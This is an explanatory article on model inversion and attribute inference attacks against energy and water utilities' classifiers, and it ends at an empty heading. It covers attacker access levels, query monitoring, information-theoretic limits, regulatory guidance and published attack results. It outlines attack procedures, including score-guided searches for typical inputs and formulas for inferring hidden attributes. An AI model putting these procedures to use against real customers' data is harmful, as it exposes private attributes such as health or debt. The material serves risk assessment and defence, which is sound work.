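# Model inversion attacks on utilities' classifiers: what outputs reveal and how far input sanitisation limits it

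## What utilities' classifiers do and what model inversion means

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Electricity, gas and water companies use classifiers to flag possible meter tampering, identify customers who need extra help, detect faults and intrusions on their networks, and grade the condition of equipment. They build these models from past records, many of them private or commercially sensitive. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), guidance from Great Britain's energy regulator, reports that the sector moved within a year from early AI pilots to increasing operational use.

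In model inversion, an attacker uses such a model's answers, or its internal parameters if they are available, to infer or reconstruct information about its training records or about an input that someone else submitted. An early demonstration targeted a model that suggested doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) surveys later attacks on images, text and graphs.

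### Four example classifiers

The table lists four classifiers. Ofgem and the research literature describe uses like these, but the exact inputs and classes are illustrative and do not come from any one company's system.

| Classifier | What goes in | What comes out | Sensitive training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter-tampering detector | One day's load curve: 48 half-hourly electricity readings | "Normal" or "suspected tampering" | Households' load curves, with the findings of theft investigations |
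| Customer-support classifier | An account record: age band, tariff, payment history, contact notes | "Standard", "payment difficulty" or "priority support" | Customers' illnesses, disabilities and debts |
| Network fault or intrusion detector | A few minutes of sensor readings and control-network traffic | "Normal", "equipment fault" or "suspected intrusion" | Operating data from substations or pumping stations, and records of past incidents |
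| Equipment-photograph classifier | A photograph from a drone or an engineer's phone | "Sound", "worn" or "urgent repair" | Pictures of sites, which may also show homes, vehicles, locks and cameras |

Researchers have built many versions of the tampering detector. *EnThM* (2026), a paper on electricity theft in smart grids, reviews detectors that use support vector machines, convolutional networks and other neural networks. Their training data come from customers' meter histories and include cases of theft. The readings are sensitive because, as Ofgem points out, fine-grained consumption data can show when residents are at home and what their routines are. The "suspected tampering" label is also sensitive, because it means the company has suspected the household of stealing or caught it doing so.

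The customer-support classifier matches Ofgem's suggestion that AI could help identify excluded customers and support the priority services registers, which list customers who qualify for extra help. People on these registers have often disclosed an illness or disability to get that help. The fault detector and the photograph classifier more often raise concerns about the company's own secrets, such as what normal operation looks like at a particular site, what an earlier intrusion looked like in the readings, and where the cameras point.

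### Training, scores and access

All four are built by supervised learning. The company starts with training data, which are past inputs, each with a label giving the class that somebody has decided is correct. For the tampering detector, the label might record what an engineer found on a visit. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer, to bring the model's answers as close to the labels as it can. The company then fixes the parameters and runs the model on new, unlabelled inputs. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call these the training stage and the deployment stage in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Model inversion happens at the deployment stage.

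Many classifiers return more than a class. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, write a classifier as two functions, one after the other:

f(x) = t(f̃(x))

Here x is the input, f̃ turns it into a score between 0 and 1 for each class, and t selects a class, usually the one with the highest score. The list of scores is the confidence vector. With two classes, a single score is enough, since the other follows from it. If the tampering detector scores one load curve at 0.55 for "suspected tampering" and another at 0.98, both get the same label, so only someone who receives the scores can tell them apart. That person can also see whether a small change to a curve raised or lowered its score.

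Some models' scores come directly from the training records. A decision tree sends each input through a series of questions to an end point, and its scores there are usually the proportions of training records of each class that reached the same point. If 89 records of one class and 11 of the other reached it, the scores are 0.89 and 0.11. Neural networks do not store these proportions, but they tend to memorise training data, which Vassilev and colleagues give as part of the reason attackers can reconstruct training samples.

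A support vector machine can store some of its training records in raw form. The ICO's *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, treats transferring such a model as transferring personal data, even without an attack. Support vector machines are commonly used to detect electricity theft, so a company that passes its detector to a contractor may also be passing on customers' load curves.

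What an attacker can do depends heavily on their level of access, and three levels are enough for most purposes. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's parameters, as a contractor with a copy of the model file could. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and see the scores, while one with label-only access sees only the chosen class.

Published definitions of these categories differ, which can cause confusion when one assessment quotes another. NIST's white-box attacker has the training data as well as the model, while the ICO's definition explicitly excludes the training data. NIST's definition suits worst-case testing but fits inversion poorly, because an attacker who already had the training records would have nothing left to recover. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) uses a looser definition that counts even partial information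 about the model or its data as white-box. NIST also has a gray-box category for intermediate cases, such as an attacker who lacks the training data but has other data with the same distribution. For more restricted access, Zhou and colleagues distinguish between services that return full scores and those that return only labels, and add a case in which a service exposes the values from an intermediate layer of the network.

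### What an attacker tries to recover

Zhou and colleagues define model inversion as the search for a reverse mapping that takes a trained model f and the attacker's prior knowledge K as inputs. The mapping produces either an approximation of the training data or some private characteristic that the model represents.

K is included because a classifier discards most of the information in its input. The tampering detector takes in 48 readings and returns what amounts to one number. A huge variety of load curves would produce that number, and most would look nothing like a household's consumption. To choose among them, the attacker needs auxiliary data, which are data the attacker already holds that resemble the private data, such as published load curves or other customers' readings. Zhou and colleagues treat inversion with no prior knowledge as a limiting case, and note that even the pioneering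 studies typically used some.

The term "model inversion" is used for attacks on three different targets. One is a hidden attribute of a known person. The attacker knows most of a customer's record and wants the missing field, such as whether the household depends on medical equipment. In the warfarin attack, for example, the attacker knew a patient's demographic details, medical history and recommended dose, and inferred a genetic marker by trying each possible value against the model. Many authors call this kind of attack attribute inference.

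How much of this counts as a leak is disputed. The ICO describes model inversion as revealing things about people in the training data that go beyond generic inferences about anyone with similar characteristics. De Cristofaro observes that a useful model may have captured a real correlation in the population, and it may then be impossible to stop someone from applying that correlation to a person whose record was never in the data. The warfarin result does not show which kind of inference the attack made. The attack predicted the marker almost as accurately as a model that the researchers trained directly on the original data to predict it, and a population-wide correlation could explain that.

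Comparing an attack's success with the baseline guess, the best inference the attacker could have made from auxiliary data without querying the model, shows how much information the model added. If the attack is then tested on people inside and outside the training set, the difference in success shows whether the added information concerns the people in the training set or customers in general.

The attacker may instead want a class representative, a reconstructed input that is typical of a class. Fredrikson and colleagues did this with face recognition, by searching for the image that the model scored highest for a chosen name. The result was alarming because each class in a face recogniser is one person, so a typical image of the class is a picture of that person. In the tampering detector, a class covers thousands of households. A typical "suspected tampering" curve might help a thief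 understand what the detector responds to, but it need not match any customer. A reconstruction could expose an individual customer or site if a company trained a model with one class for each, for example to recognise which household a load curve came from. Anyone assessing a utility's classifier should therefore check early how many people or places each class covers.

The remaining target is the private input behind an observed output. The attacker has seen the scores that the model returned for somebody else's input, perhaps in a log or on a contractor's screen, and tries to recover that input. One method is to submit many other inputs, record the outputs, and train a second model to map outputs back to inputs. The victim's data need not be in the training set, so protections that apply only to training records do not help. How much the attacker can recover depends on how much information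 the output contains. A two-class detector's single score reveals very little about 48 readings, whereas a long confidence vector or the output of an intermediate layer may reveal a good deal more.

### Where inversion sits among other attacks

NIST's taxonomy groups attacks on classifiers chiefly by the attacker's goal: disrupting the service, forcing wrong answers or obtaining private information. The privacy attacks are data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference and model extraction. Model inversion comes under data reconstruction. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more narrowly than the ICO does, for attacks that recover class representatives, and describe attribute inference separately in the same passage.

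Vassilev and colleagues also note that inversion produces images semantically similar to those in the training set, but "it cannot directly reconstruct the training data of the model." This limit applies to one family of attacks, and they go on to describe others that do recover training records under stronger assumptions. In one, the attacker already knows every training record except the one in question. In another, the attacker has the parameters of a two-class neural network and reconstructs training data from them; later work extended the method to networks with more classes. The tampering detector is also a two-class model, so NIST's statement should not reassure a company whose model file has leaked, though whether the method would work on load curves is a separate question.

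Several other attacks resemble inversion or use some of the same techniques:

- Membership inference establishes whether a particular record was in the training set, for example whether a given household was among the theft cases.
- Property inference recovers a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of customers in it who are in debt.
- Model extraction gives the attacker a copy or a working equivalent of the model, and no customer's record directly.
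- Evasion means altering an input so that the model misclassifies it, as when a thief reshapes the readings to obtain the answer "normal".
- Gradient inversion belongs to federated learning, in which several parties train one model together by exchanging updates instead of data, and the attacker reconstructs training inputs from those updates.

Extraction is relevant even to a company that cares only about its customers' data. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify inversion as a flow from model to data and extraction as a flow from model to model, and note that a successful extraction can make inversion possible. The attacker collects answers from the deployed classifier and uses them to train a surrogate model that behaves similarly. The attacker then has white-box access to the surrogate and can work on it without sending the company any more queries.

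### Checking one input and watching many

Input sanitisation means checking, rejecting or altering a single input before it reaches the model. For the tampering detector, this could mean refusing a load curve with 47 readings or a negative value, capping a reading that exceeds what the supply cable can carry, or rejecting an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the company's training data. The term is easy to confuse with training-data sanitisation, which happens before the model is trained. Vassilev and colleagues discuss training-data sanitisation as a remedy for poisoning, where an attacker plants bad records in the training set.

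Query monitoring means looking for suspicious patterns across many queries from one or more users, where a query is one input and the answer it received. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, makes the same division under other names in *Input threats*. Its "anomalous input handling" covers an input that is invalid or far from the training data, and its "unwanted input series handling" covers patterns visible only across many inputs.

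An example from the attacker's side shows most clearly why both are needed. Suppose someone with black-box access wants a typical "suspected tampering" curve. The attacker starts from an ordinary load curve, raises the six o'clock reading slightly and submits the result. If the score goes up, the attacker keeps the change and tries another reading; if it goes down, the attacker reverses it. All 48 readings in every curve can be plausible. A sanitiser checks only the current input, so if the starting curve passes, its near-copies will mostly pass too. The sequence reveals the attack because it contains hundreds of almost identical curves from one account, with scores that drift upwards. OWASP lists this combination of small deviations between inputs and a general rise in confidence as a possible sign of inversion or of a search for evasive inputs. It says inversion without knowledge of the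 model takes thousands of queries, which leaves a good deal to observe.

A sanitiser is still useful against a careless attacker who begins with random noise, because it can block the first input, before there is a series of queries to monitor. Monitoring works only if the company can tell which queries belong together, and an attacker with twenty accounts can spread the sequence across all of them.

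Neither control can do much against some attacks. An attacker who reads another customer's scores from a log can study the output of a legitimate query. When a supplier hands over the whole model, the recipient can run it privately as often as they like. The ICO recommends monitoring queries where users reach a model through an online interface, but acknowledges that monitoring is harder for a provider that has handed over the model.

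## Listing who can query the classifier and what each answer can reveal

An assessor should first list every way someone can get an answer from the classifier. For each route, the list should record who chooses the input, what the classifier returns, what the recipient already knows and how many queries they can make. The table gives a partial example for the tampering detector. The entries are illustrative because companies connect their systems differently.

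| Route | Who chooses the input | What comes back | What the recipient may already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer app | The household's meter, once a day | A notice that readings look unusual, or nothing | A great deal about one home |
| Contractor portal | The company, which assigns the cases | Label, score and often the load curve | Addresses, and what engineers found on site |
| Supplier interface, through which another firm's software calls the model | The other firm, freely | Label and unrounded score | Load curves from its other clients |
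| Internal batch job | The company's database, every night | A stored table of every household's score | Customers' names and account records |
| Compromised account | Same as for the account's owner | Same as for the account's owner | Data stolen or bought elsewhere |
| Copy of the model file | The holder, without limit | The parameters, and a score for any input | Whatever the vendor or contractor holds |

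An attacker who builds up a curve by changing one reading at a time must be able to submit curves at will. A firm on the supplier interface could do that thousands of times a day. A customer who tampers with their own meter can also choose an input, but the detector scores only one curve a day, so a thousand queries would take nearly three years. The batch job accepts no outside queries, but it may expose more people than any other route because anyone who can read its output table can copy every household's score at once.

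The model file needs its own entry in the inventory because a company cannot take it back once it has been shared. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a query service, where the provider decides who may ask and what to answer, and can shut the service down, although users keep the answers they already have. The inventory should therefore also cover past access, since a contractor whose login ended last year may still have a spreadsheet of exported scores.

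People without authorised access also belong on the list, because, as the ICO points out, an attack can come from anyone who has access to the model or its answers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, gives a worked example of such a list in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). In the example, a research institute holds a table of patient data behind strong security, but still counts as possible recipients its own authorised staff, people who receive the table by mistake, hackers, public authorities, and anyone to whom these might pass it.

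The institute leaves out people who know the patients personally because it considers them extremely unlikely to end up with a leaked copy. An energy company would often struggle to justify that exclusion, because a landlord or former partner may still have the password to a household's app, and a local engineer may know the family.

Some routes will not appear on the company's system diagrams. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI and may need an internet connection to work. It advises operators to make vendors disclose these features, where the models are hosted and how operational data is used. Ofgem warns about "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without the company's knowledge.

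Explanations are also easy to overlook. Ofgem suggests that companies tell customers the main factors behind AI decisions that materially affect them, while the ICO warns that some methods of explaining a model can make privacy attacks easier. The ICO expects the plain-language explanations given to customers to pose little risk to commercial secrets. A technical explanation showing how much each of the 48 readings contributed to a score is much more detailed, so the inventory should list it separately.

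### Conditions that raise the risk

Detailed outputs and high query limits both give an attacker more information. Withholding confidence scores gives the attacker less feedback to guide a step-by-step search, though the ICO notes that some users need the scores to judge how far to rely on an answer.

The attacker's auxiliary data can matter as much as anything the company returns. The EDPB lists factors that affect how easily someone can identify people from data, including the amount of detail about each person, the precision of each value, how much people's records differ, and the additional information available. The detail in half-hourly load curves makes identification easier, since they hold 48 values a day, whereas a monthly bill may hold one total. The EDPB also says that most documented techniques run in a reasonable time on ordinary hardware, and expects AI agents to reduce the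 cost further. An assessor should not dismiss a route just because its users lack specialist skills.

Risk also rises when a class corresponds to one person or site, as in face recognition. A similar risk can arise without a separate class for each person. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) gives the example of automated lip-reading, where a model becomes much more accurate for a speaker once it has trained on that speaker's data. A detector tuned to one large factory's consumption would raise the same concern, and the factory's operator might consider its production schedule a trade secret.

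Memorisation is harder to see from outside. The ICO links it to overfitting, in which a model learns the details of particular training examples instead of general patterns. A model can overfit when it has too many input features, too few examples, or both. Confirmed tampering cases are usually much rarer than ordinary households, so the most sensitive class may also have the fewest examples. An assessor should ask how many distinct households each class contains, since 3,000 daily curves might come from only ten homes. Avoiding overfitting reduces the risk, but the ICO warns that models that don't overfit can still be vulnerable.

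### How many answers a reconstruction needs

A counting argument gives the minimum number of answers an attacker needs to reconstruct a record completely. It measures information in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities.

Suppose each answer can take one of L values. A series of n answers can then come out in at most Lⁿ different ways. This is true even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the previous answer, because each answer divides the remaining possibilities into at most L groups. To tell N possible records apart, the attacker needs Lⁿ to be at least N, which means:

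n ≥ log₂(N) / log₂(L)

If the company stores each of the 48 readings in a load curve as 8 bits, the whole curve occupies 48 × 8 = 384 bits, so there are 2³⁸⁴ possible curves. The table shows the minimum number of answers needed to single out one of them.

| What each answer contains | Possible answers | Maximum bits per answer | Minimum answers for 384 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class label | 2 | 1 | 384 |
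| Five-class label | 5 | 2.32 | 166 |
| Two-class score, rounded to two decimals | 101 | 6.66 | 58 |
| Five-class confidence vector, rounded to two decimals and summing to 1 | 4,598,126 | 22.13 | 18 |
| Explanation with 48 contributions, each taking one of 101 values | 101⁴⁸ | 319.6 | 2 |

The score runs from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, so it has 101 possible values. Returning a label with the score adds no information if the label depends only on whether the score passes a known threshold. The explanation can carry far more information than the score or label, so it needs its own line in the inventory.

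These minimums do not predict how many queries a real attack would take, because they are calculated as if every answer were as informative as possible, and answers rarely are. If the detector flags one curve in a hundred, the label for a randomly chosen curve carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because it is nearly always "normal". Two almost identical curves will usually get almost identical scores, so the attacker learns little from the second score. The minimums are useful mainly for showing which attacks are impossible. For example, nobody can recover an arbitrary 384-bit curve from 20 rounded scores alone.

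The limit on what one answer can reveal is most reassuring when the attacker wants the private input behind an observed output. Someone who sees a household's rounded score on a contractor's screen has one answer about that household's curve, which carries at most 6.66 bits on average. Sending the detector thousands of other curves will teach the attacker how it behaves, which helps in interpreting the score but adds no information about the household's curve. The limit rises if the company logs more than one output for the same curve. Scores from five versions of the detector could together carry up to 33 bits, and a detailed explanation could reveal most of the curve.

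#### What auxiliary data changes

The figure of 384 bits assumes the attacker considers every possible curve equally likely, including curves no home would produce. Real households use little electricity at night and more in the evening, and each reading helps predict the next. If published load curves let an attacker narrow the possibilities to a million, identifying the right one takes just under 20 bits, and the minimum falls from 166 five-class labels to 9, or from 58 rounded scores to 3.

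An attacker may also need much less than the full curve. A record of whether anyone was at home in each half-hour of a day takes at most 48 bits, which 8 rounded scores could carry in principle. A hidden yes-or-no attribute, such as whether a customer depends on medical equipment, takes at most one bit, which a single label could carry. Counting bits therefore cannot rule out attribute inference, so the company has to test for it.

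#### What the model never stored

The model computes each answer from its parameters and the attacker's query. The attacker already knows the query, so anything new an answer reveals about a training record must come from the parameters. If training would have produced exactly the same parameters without a particular household's record, every answer would also have been the same, and no number of queries could extract that record from the model.

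A model's size limits how much training data it can store. A simple logistic regression on 48 readings has 49 parameters, one weight for each reading plus a constant. At 32 bits each, they occupy 1,568 bits. If the company trained the model on 10,000 independent curves, the parameters could hold at most 0.16 bits per curve on average, but they could in principle store four curves in full, at 384 bits each. A neural network with a million parameters occupies 32 million bits, while all 10,000 curves take up only 3.84 million, so it could in principle store every curve. Brännvall and colleagues similarly contrast a linear regression, whose few coefficients summarise the training data, with large models that have the capacity to retain details of individual records.

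When regulators decide whether a model contains personal data, they have to distinguish a leak from a correct guess based on patterns in the population, and they cannot do that with the counting argument.

### What the guidance asks for

Four sets of guidance apply directly to the inventory, but only two use the term "model inversion". An assessor who searches for the term could wrongly conclude that the other two contain nothing relevant to it.

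In its May 2026 guidance, Ofgem does not use the term "model inversion", but it describes an AI model as "a data asset in its own right" and asks companies to control how the model is used and who can access it and the data behind it. Ofgem lists memorisation among the new vulnerabilities that AI brings, and warns that combined datasets can become more sensitive than their parts. It also says that a company cannot outsource responsibility for security or data privacy, so a vendor-hosted model still belongs in the company's inventory. The guidance sets out good practice and creates no new licence conditions. Ofgem's enforcement powers, which include fines of up to 10% of turnover, apply to breaches of existing obligations. Operators of essential services also have duties under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which matter for a fault detector that holds no personal data.

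The main text of the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners does not name inversion either. It concerns operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment, so it fits the fault detector better than the customer-support classifier. The guidance is voluntary and recommends that operators take an inventory of AI components and anything that relies on them, and log the inputs and outputs. It also describes the risk that inversion exploits. Voltage, pressure and flow readings may be of interest only briefly, but a model trained on them may retain them in statistical form for much longer. A company that deletes its raw readings after 30 days should therefore check how old its models are.

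The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names model inversion in its glossary and in its advice on threat modelling. The code is voluntary, but it distinguishes between what an organisation "shall" do to follow it and what it "should" do. Organisations "shall" keep a comprehensive inventory of assets and their connections, and log system and user actions. Developers who offer outside customers an API "shall" also apply controls against attacks through it, such as limits on access rates. Considering inversion in threat modelling is only a "should", as is checking that outputs do not let users reverse engineer the training data. A company could therefore meet the code's firm requirements without running an inversion test.

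The code's definition of inversion covers recovering sensitive information about training data, but not recovering someone else's input from an observed score. A company that copies the definition into its threat model should add the second case.

The ICO's guidance on AI security defines model inversion and describes attacks in detail. In its audit toolkit, *Information security and integrity*, the ICO tells organisations to assess inversion among the security risks specific to AI models. It also tells them to assess security risks thoroughly in the data protection impact assessment, where a company sets out the risks of a project that uses personal data. An exposure inventory would fit well in that document.

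The UK regulator, the ICO, last issued a full version of its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) in March 2023. Regulations requiring it to prepare a statutory AI code of practice came into force on 12 May 2026, according to a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). In an update on 29 May, the ICO (2026) listed developing the code among its work for the coming year.

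### When the model itself may be personal data

Data protection law gives people rights over their personal data, including the right to see it and, in some cases, to have it erased. Veale and colleagues argued in 2018 that these rights could extend to a trained model, in which case the company would have to treat the model file much as it treats a customer database.

Veale and colleagues based their argument on an analogy with pseudonymised data. When a company replaces customers' names with codes and keeps the key separately, European law still treats the coded records as personal data, because someone with the key can reconnect them to people. In the analogy, a model that is vulnerable to inversion corresponds to the coded records, and the attacker's auxiliary data correspond to the key. Veale and colleagues concluded that if one organisation holds both and the attack works, the model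 should count as personal data along with the auxiliary data. They also saw legal grounds for the same conclusion when different organisations hold the two. However, they were cautious about the practical threat and knew of no documented inversion attacks outside research.

EU regulators have since adopted a test that depends on the model. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant for every person concerned. *PETLP* (2025), a paper on using social media data in AI research, quotes the passage where the opinion names model inversion among the attacks that testing could cover.

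The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines explain how to distinguish a leak about a person from a correct guess based on the population. The company compares a model trained with the person's records to one trained without them. If an inference about the person works equally well on both, it comes from the population at large and does not make the model personal data. Suppose a model infers that a household has an electric car because its consumption jumps at midnight. If a model trained without that household's records makes the same inference, the inference does not depend on those records. The guidelines were open for consultation until 30 October 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's guide *Schrödinger's data* (2026), and the final version may differ.

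This standard is hard to meet with test results because it applies to every individual, while most tests report an average. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. On 1,000 training records, it would produce about one flag by chance even if nothing leaked, so the result could look clean even if several customers were exposed.

Whether the model counts as anonymous can also depend on who holds it. Under the draft guidelines, the same information may be anonymous for one organisation and personal data for another that has the means to identify people. However, a contractor that processes the model on the energy company's behalf cannot rely on its own inability to identify people, because the model is assessed from the perspective of the energy company, which has the customer database. The inventory should therefore record whether each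 outside organisation acts on the company's instructions or for its own purposes.

These EU documents do not bind the UK regulator. The ICO says that models can inadvertently contain personal data, and that an organisation supplying a model to others should assess whether it contains personal data or could reveal it under attack. Neither the ICO nor the EDPB treats every trained model as personal data. Both leave the company to assess each model and justify the result.

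The outcome matters most when a customer asks the company to erase their data. Ofgem says there are currently no practical and robust methods for removing data from a trained model. One option it gives is to delete the model, remove the customer's records from the training data and retrain. For that to work, the company must also find every copy of the old model, including those held by vendors and contractors.

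## Testing whether a customer's hidden attribute can be inferred

The company has to test for attribute inference directly, because a single answer from the classifier could reveal a hidden yes-or-no attribute. An assessor can run the attack on the company's own customers, whose true values for the attribute are already on file.

### The warfarin attack

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, attacked a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes, so the model uses genetic markers along with details such as age, height and weight. The attacker wants to learn one of the markers. The researchers assumed that the attacker could query the model and knew the patient's stable dose, the one doctors eventually settled on. The attacker also knew some or all of the patient's other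 details, how common each value of each field was, and how large the model's errors usually were.

The attack has five steps:

1. Fill in the fields that the attacker knows.
2. Try one possible value of the hidden marker and get the model's predicted dose.
3. Work out how probable the patient's real dose would be, given that prediction.
4. Multiply the result by how common the value is among patients.
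5. Repeat for every possible value and choose the one with the highest total.

As a formula, the total for a candidate value v is:

score(v) = Σ π(y, f(x′)) × p₁(x′₁) × p₂(x′₂) × … × p_d(x′_d)

The sum covers every complete record x′ that contains v and agrees with the fields the attacker knows. The model's prediction for that record is f(x′), and y is the real outcome. The term π(y, f(x′)) is the probability of y when the model predicts f(x′), and each p is the frequency of one field's value. If only one field is missing, the sum has a single term. The frequencies of the known fields are then the same for every candidate and can be dropped:

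score(v) = π(y, f(x′)) × p(v)

For a model that predicts a number, π is a bell curve centred on the prediction, and the attacker sets its width from the model's published error. For a classifier, the attacker can use a confusion matrix, a table showing how often records of each true class receive each predicted class.

Multiplying the frequencies assumes that the fields are independent. If they are, no other rule using the same information makes fewer mistakes on average. Real fields are often related, so a careful attacker would replace p(v) with the frequency of v among people who share the target's known details.

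The researchers trained the model on 2,644 patients and kept another 853 for validation. A marker in the gene VKORC1 has three possible values, and always guessing the most common one was correct for 36% of patients. The attack raised this to about 58%. A model trained directly to predict the marker did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack. For the other gene, CYP2C9, always guessing the most common value was correct for 75% of patients, and neither the attack nor the directly trained model improved on that.

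### Decision trees

Fredrikson and colleagues adapted the attack to decision trees in 2015. Their black-box version uses a confusion matrix, as described above. The white-box version also uses the number of training records that followed each path through the tree. The hosting service BigML published these counts with its downloadable models.

They tested both versions on trees that other people had trained on two surveys. One tree predicted how people like their steak cooked, and the attacker tried to infer whether each of 332 respondents had ever cheated on a partner. The other predicted how happy people were in their marriages, and the attacker tried to infer whether each of 16,127 respondents had watched an X-rated film in the past year. In the table, precision is the share of people named as "yes" who had answered yes. Recall is the share of all the "yes" respondents whom the attack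 named.

| Survey | Attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | Black-box | 85.7% | 21.1% |
| Steak | White-box | 100% | 21.1% |
| Marriage | Black-box | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| Marriage | White-box | 100% | 0.7% |

In the steak survey, these percentages correspond to about 57 people who had admitted cheating. The white-box attack correctly identified 12 of them and wrongly identified nobody, while the black-box attack also identified 12 correctly but two people wrongly. Accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right, was only 3.5 points higher for the white-box attack (86.4%) than for answering "no" for everyone (82.9%). An assessor who reported only that gain would miss that the attack had exposed 12 people's answers with no false positives.

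### Medical equipment in the home

Suppose 5% of an electricity company's customers have medical equipment at home, and the customer-support classifier uses this as an input. An attacker knows the rest of a customer's record and that the customer receives priority support. The attacker submits the record twice, once with equipment and once without. The classifier gives "priority support" a score of 0.80 with the equipment and 0.10 without it.

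If the scores are reliable probabilities, the attacker can weight each one by how common the attribute is:

- With equipment: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04
- Without equipment: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

The probability that this customer has medical equipment is therefore 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. The best guess is still that the customer doesn't have it, even though the classifier's score is eight times higher with the equipment than without.

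The table shows what would happen with 10,000 customers if the same scores applied to all of them.

| | Priority support | Other classes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment at home | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| No equipment | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

An attacker who wants a list of likely equipment users can take the 1,350 priority customers, of whom 400 have equipment. A random list of the same length would contain about 68 equipment users. A test based on accuracy would miss this risk, because guessing "no" for everyone is right 95% of the time with or without the classifier.

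The best guess changes to "yes" once more than one customer in nine has the equipment. For example, if 20% of customers over 80 had it, the same two scores would give a 67% probability that a priority customer in that group has it, which an average across all customers would not show.

In this example, anyone who already knew that 30% of priority customers have medical equipment could reach the same conclusion without querying the classifier.

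### A leak or a pattern in the population

The main objection to such results, raised earlier, is that the attack may have found a pattern in the population rather than a leak from anyone's record. One check is to compare the attack with imputation, which fills in missing values using patterns in complete records. An attacker can impute the attribute from auxiliary data without access to the classifier, so imputation is a natural baseline.

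Another check is to compare the attack's accuracy on people inside and outside the training data. In the warfarin study, the attack was 3 percentage points more accurate for VKORC1 on the training patients than on the validation patients. The researchers repeated the comparison with 100 different splits of the data and again found higher accuracy for training patients, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. So the model leaked something about the people it was trained on, but most of the 22-point gain over the baseline guess seems to have come from a pattern that also held for other patients.

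#### Confidence-based and label-only attacks

*Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) presents two attacks that do not require knowing how common each value of the hidden attribute is. In both, the attacker already knows the person's true class, submits their record to the model once for each possible value of the attribute, and compares the model's outputs with that class.

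The confidence-based attack picks the attribute value that produces the correct class. If several values do, it picks the one with the highest confidence. If none does, it picks the one that gives a wrong class with the lowest confidence. The label-only attack first collects the people for whom exactly one value produces the correct class. It treats that value as true, trains a second model on their records, and uses that model to predict the attribute for everyone.

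In one test, the classifier predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the hidden attribute was whether they were married. The training data covered 35,222 people from a US census dataset. Against a decision tree, the confidence-based attack inferred marital status correctly for 70.3% of them and the label-only attack for 70.1%. The 2014 method was correct for 61.3%, and always guessing "single" was correct for 52.0%. Each attack took two queries per person, or 70,444 in total. Every query was a plausible customer record, so input sanitisation would be unlikely to reject it.

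The results were much weaker on the marriage survey, where 19.8% of the people in the training data had watched an X-rated film. Against a decision tree, 25.4% of the people flagged by the confidence-based attack had done so. The figure for the label-only attack was 21.1%, little better than picking people at random.

Even the stronger census result may depend little on the training records. When Mehnaz and colleagues ran the label-only attack against a neural network, the attack's second model relied entirely on income. The published counts of right and wrong guesses exactly match those produced by guessing "married" for everyone earning over $50,000 and "single" for everyone else. The attacker already knew each person's income class, so an attacker who also knew that high earners are usually married could have guessed correctly for the same 70.1% of people without querying the network.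 The attacks also worked equally well on 10,000 people whom the researchers had left out of the training data.

#### Comparing the attacks with imputation

To test the objection, Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, trained neural networks on 50,000 records from a Texas hospital dataset and, separately, on 50,000 from a US census dataset. Guessing the most common value beat three existing black-box attacks, including the confidence-based attack of Mehnaz and colleagues, in three of four comparisons.

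The next task was closer to what an attacker might want. The attacker had to list 100 patients likely to be Hispanic, when about 28% of all the patients were. The table shows the share of the 100 names that were correct, by the number of complete records the attacker already had from the same population.

| Attacker's auxiliary records | Imputation alone | Imputation with black-box scores | Imputation with white-box access |
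|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 5,000 auxiliary records, access to the model made no clear difference. An attacker using only black-box scores was right 28% of the time, no better than choosing names at random, and adding the scores to imputation usually produced gains within the margin of error. White-box access was much more useful to an attacker with few records. The white-box attack finds the ten units in the network whose activity best tracks the hidden attribute. In the census data, the task was to find the 6% of people who were Asian. An attacker with 500 records was right 82% of the time using the white-box attack alone, compared with 25% using imputation.

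The white-box attack still seems to reveal information about the population rather than particular records. In the hospital data, Jayaraman and Evans looked for Hispanic patients whom imputation would have missed but the white-box attack identified with high confidence. They found about 39 per run, removed them from the training data and retrained the model. The attack still exposed about 23 of the 39, along with about 11 patients it had not exposed before.

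They also tried differential privacy, a training guarantee that bounds how much any one record can change the resulting model. On the hospital data, the white-box attack was then right for 49% of the 100 patients it named among training patients and 48% among other patients. The guarantee should make these rates nearly equal, but it did not stop the inference because the model still contained the pattern in the population.

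#### When the objection fails

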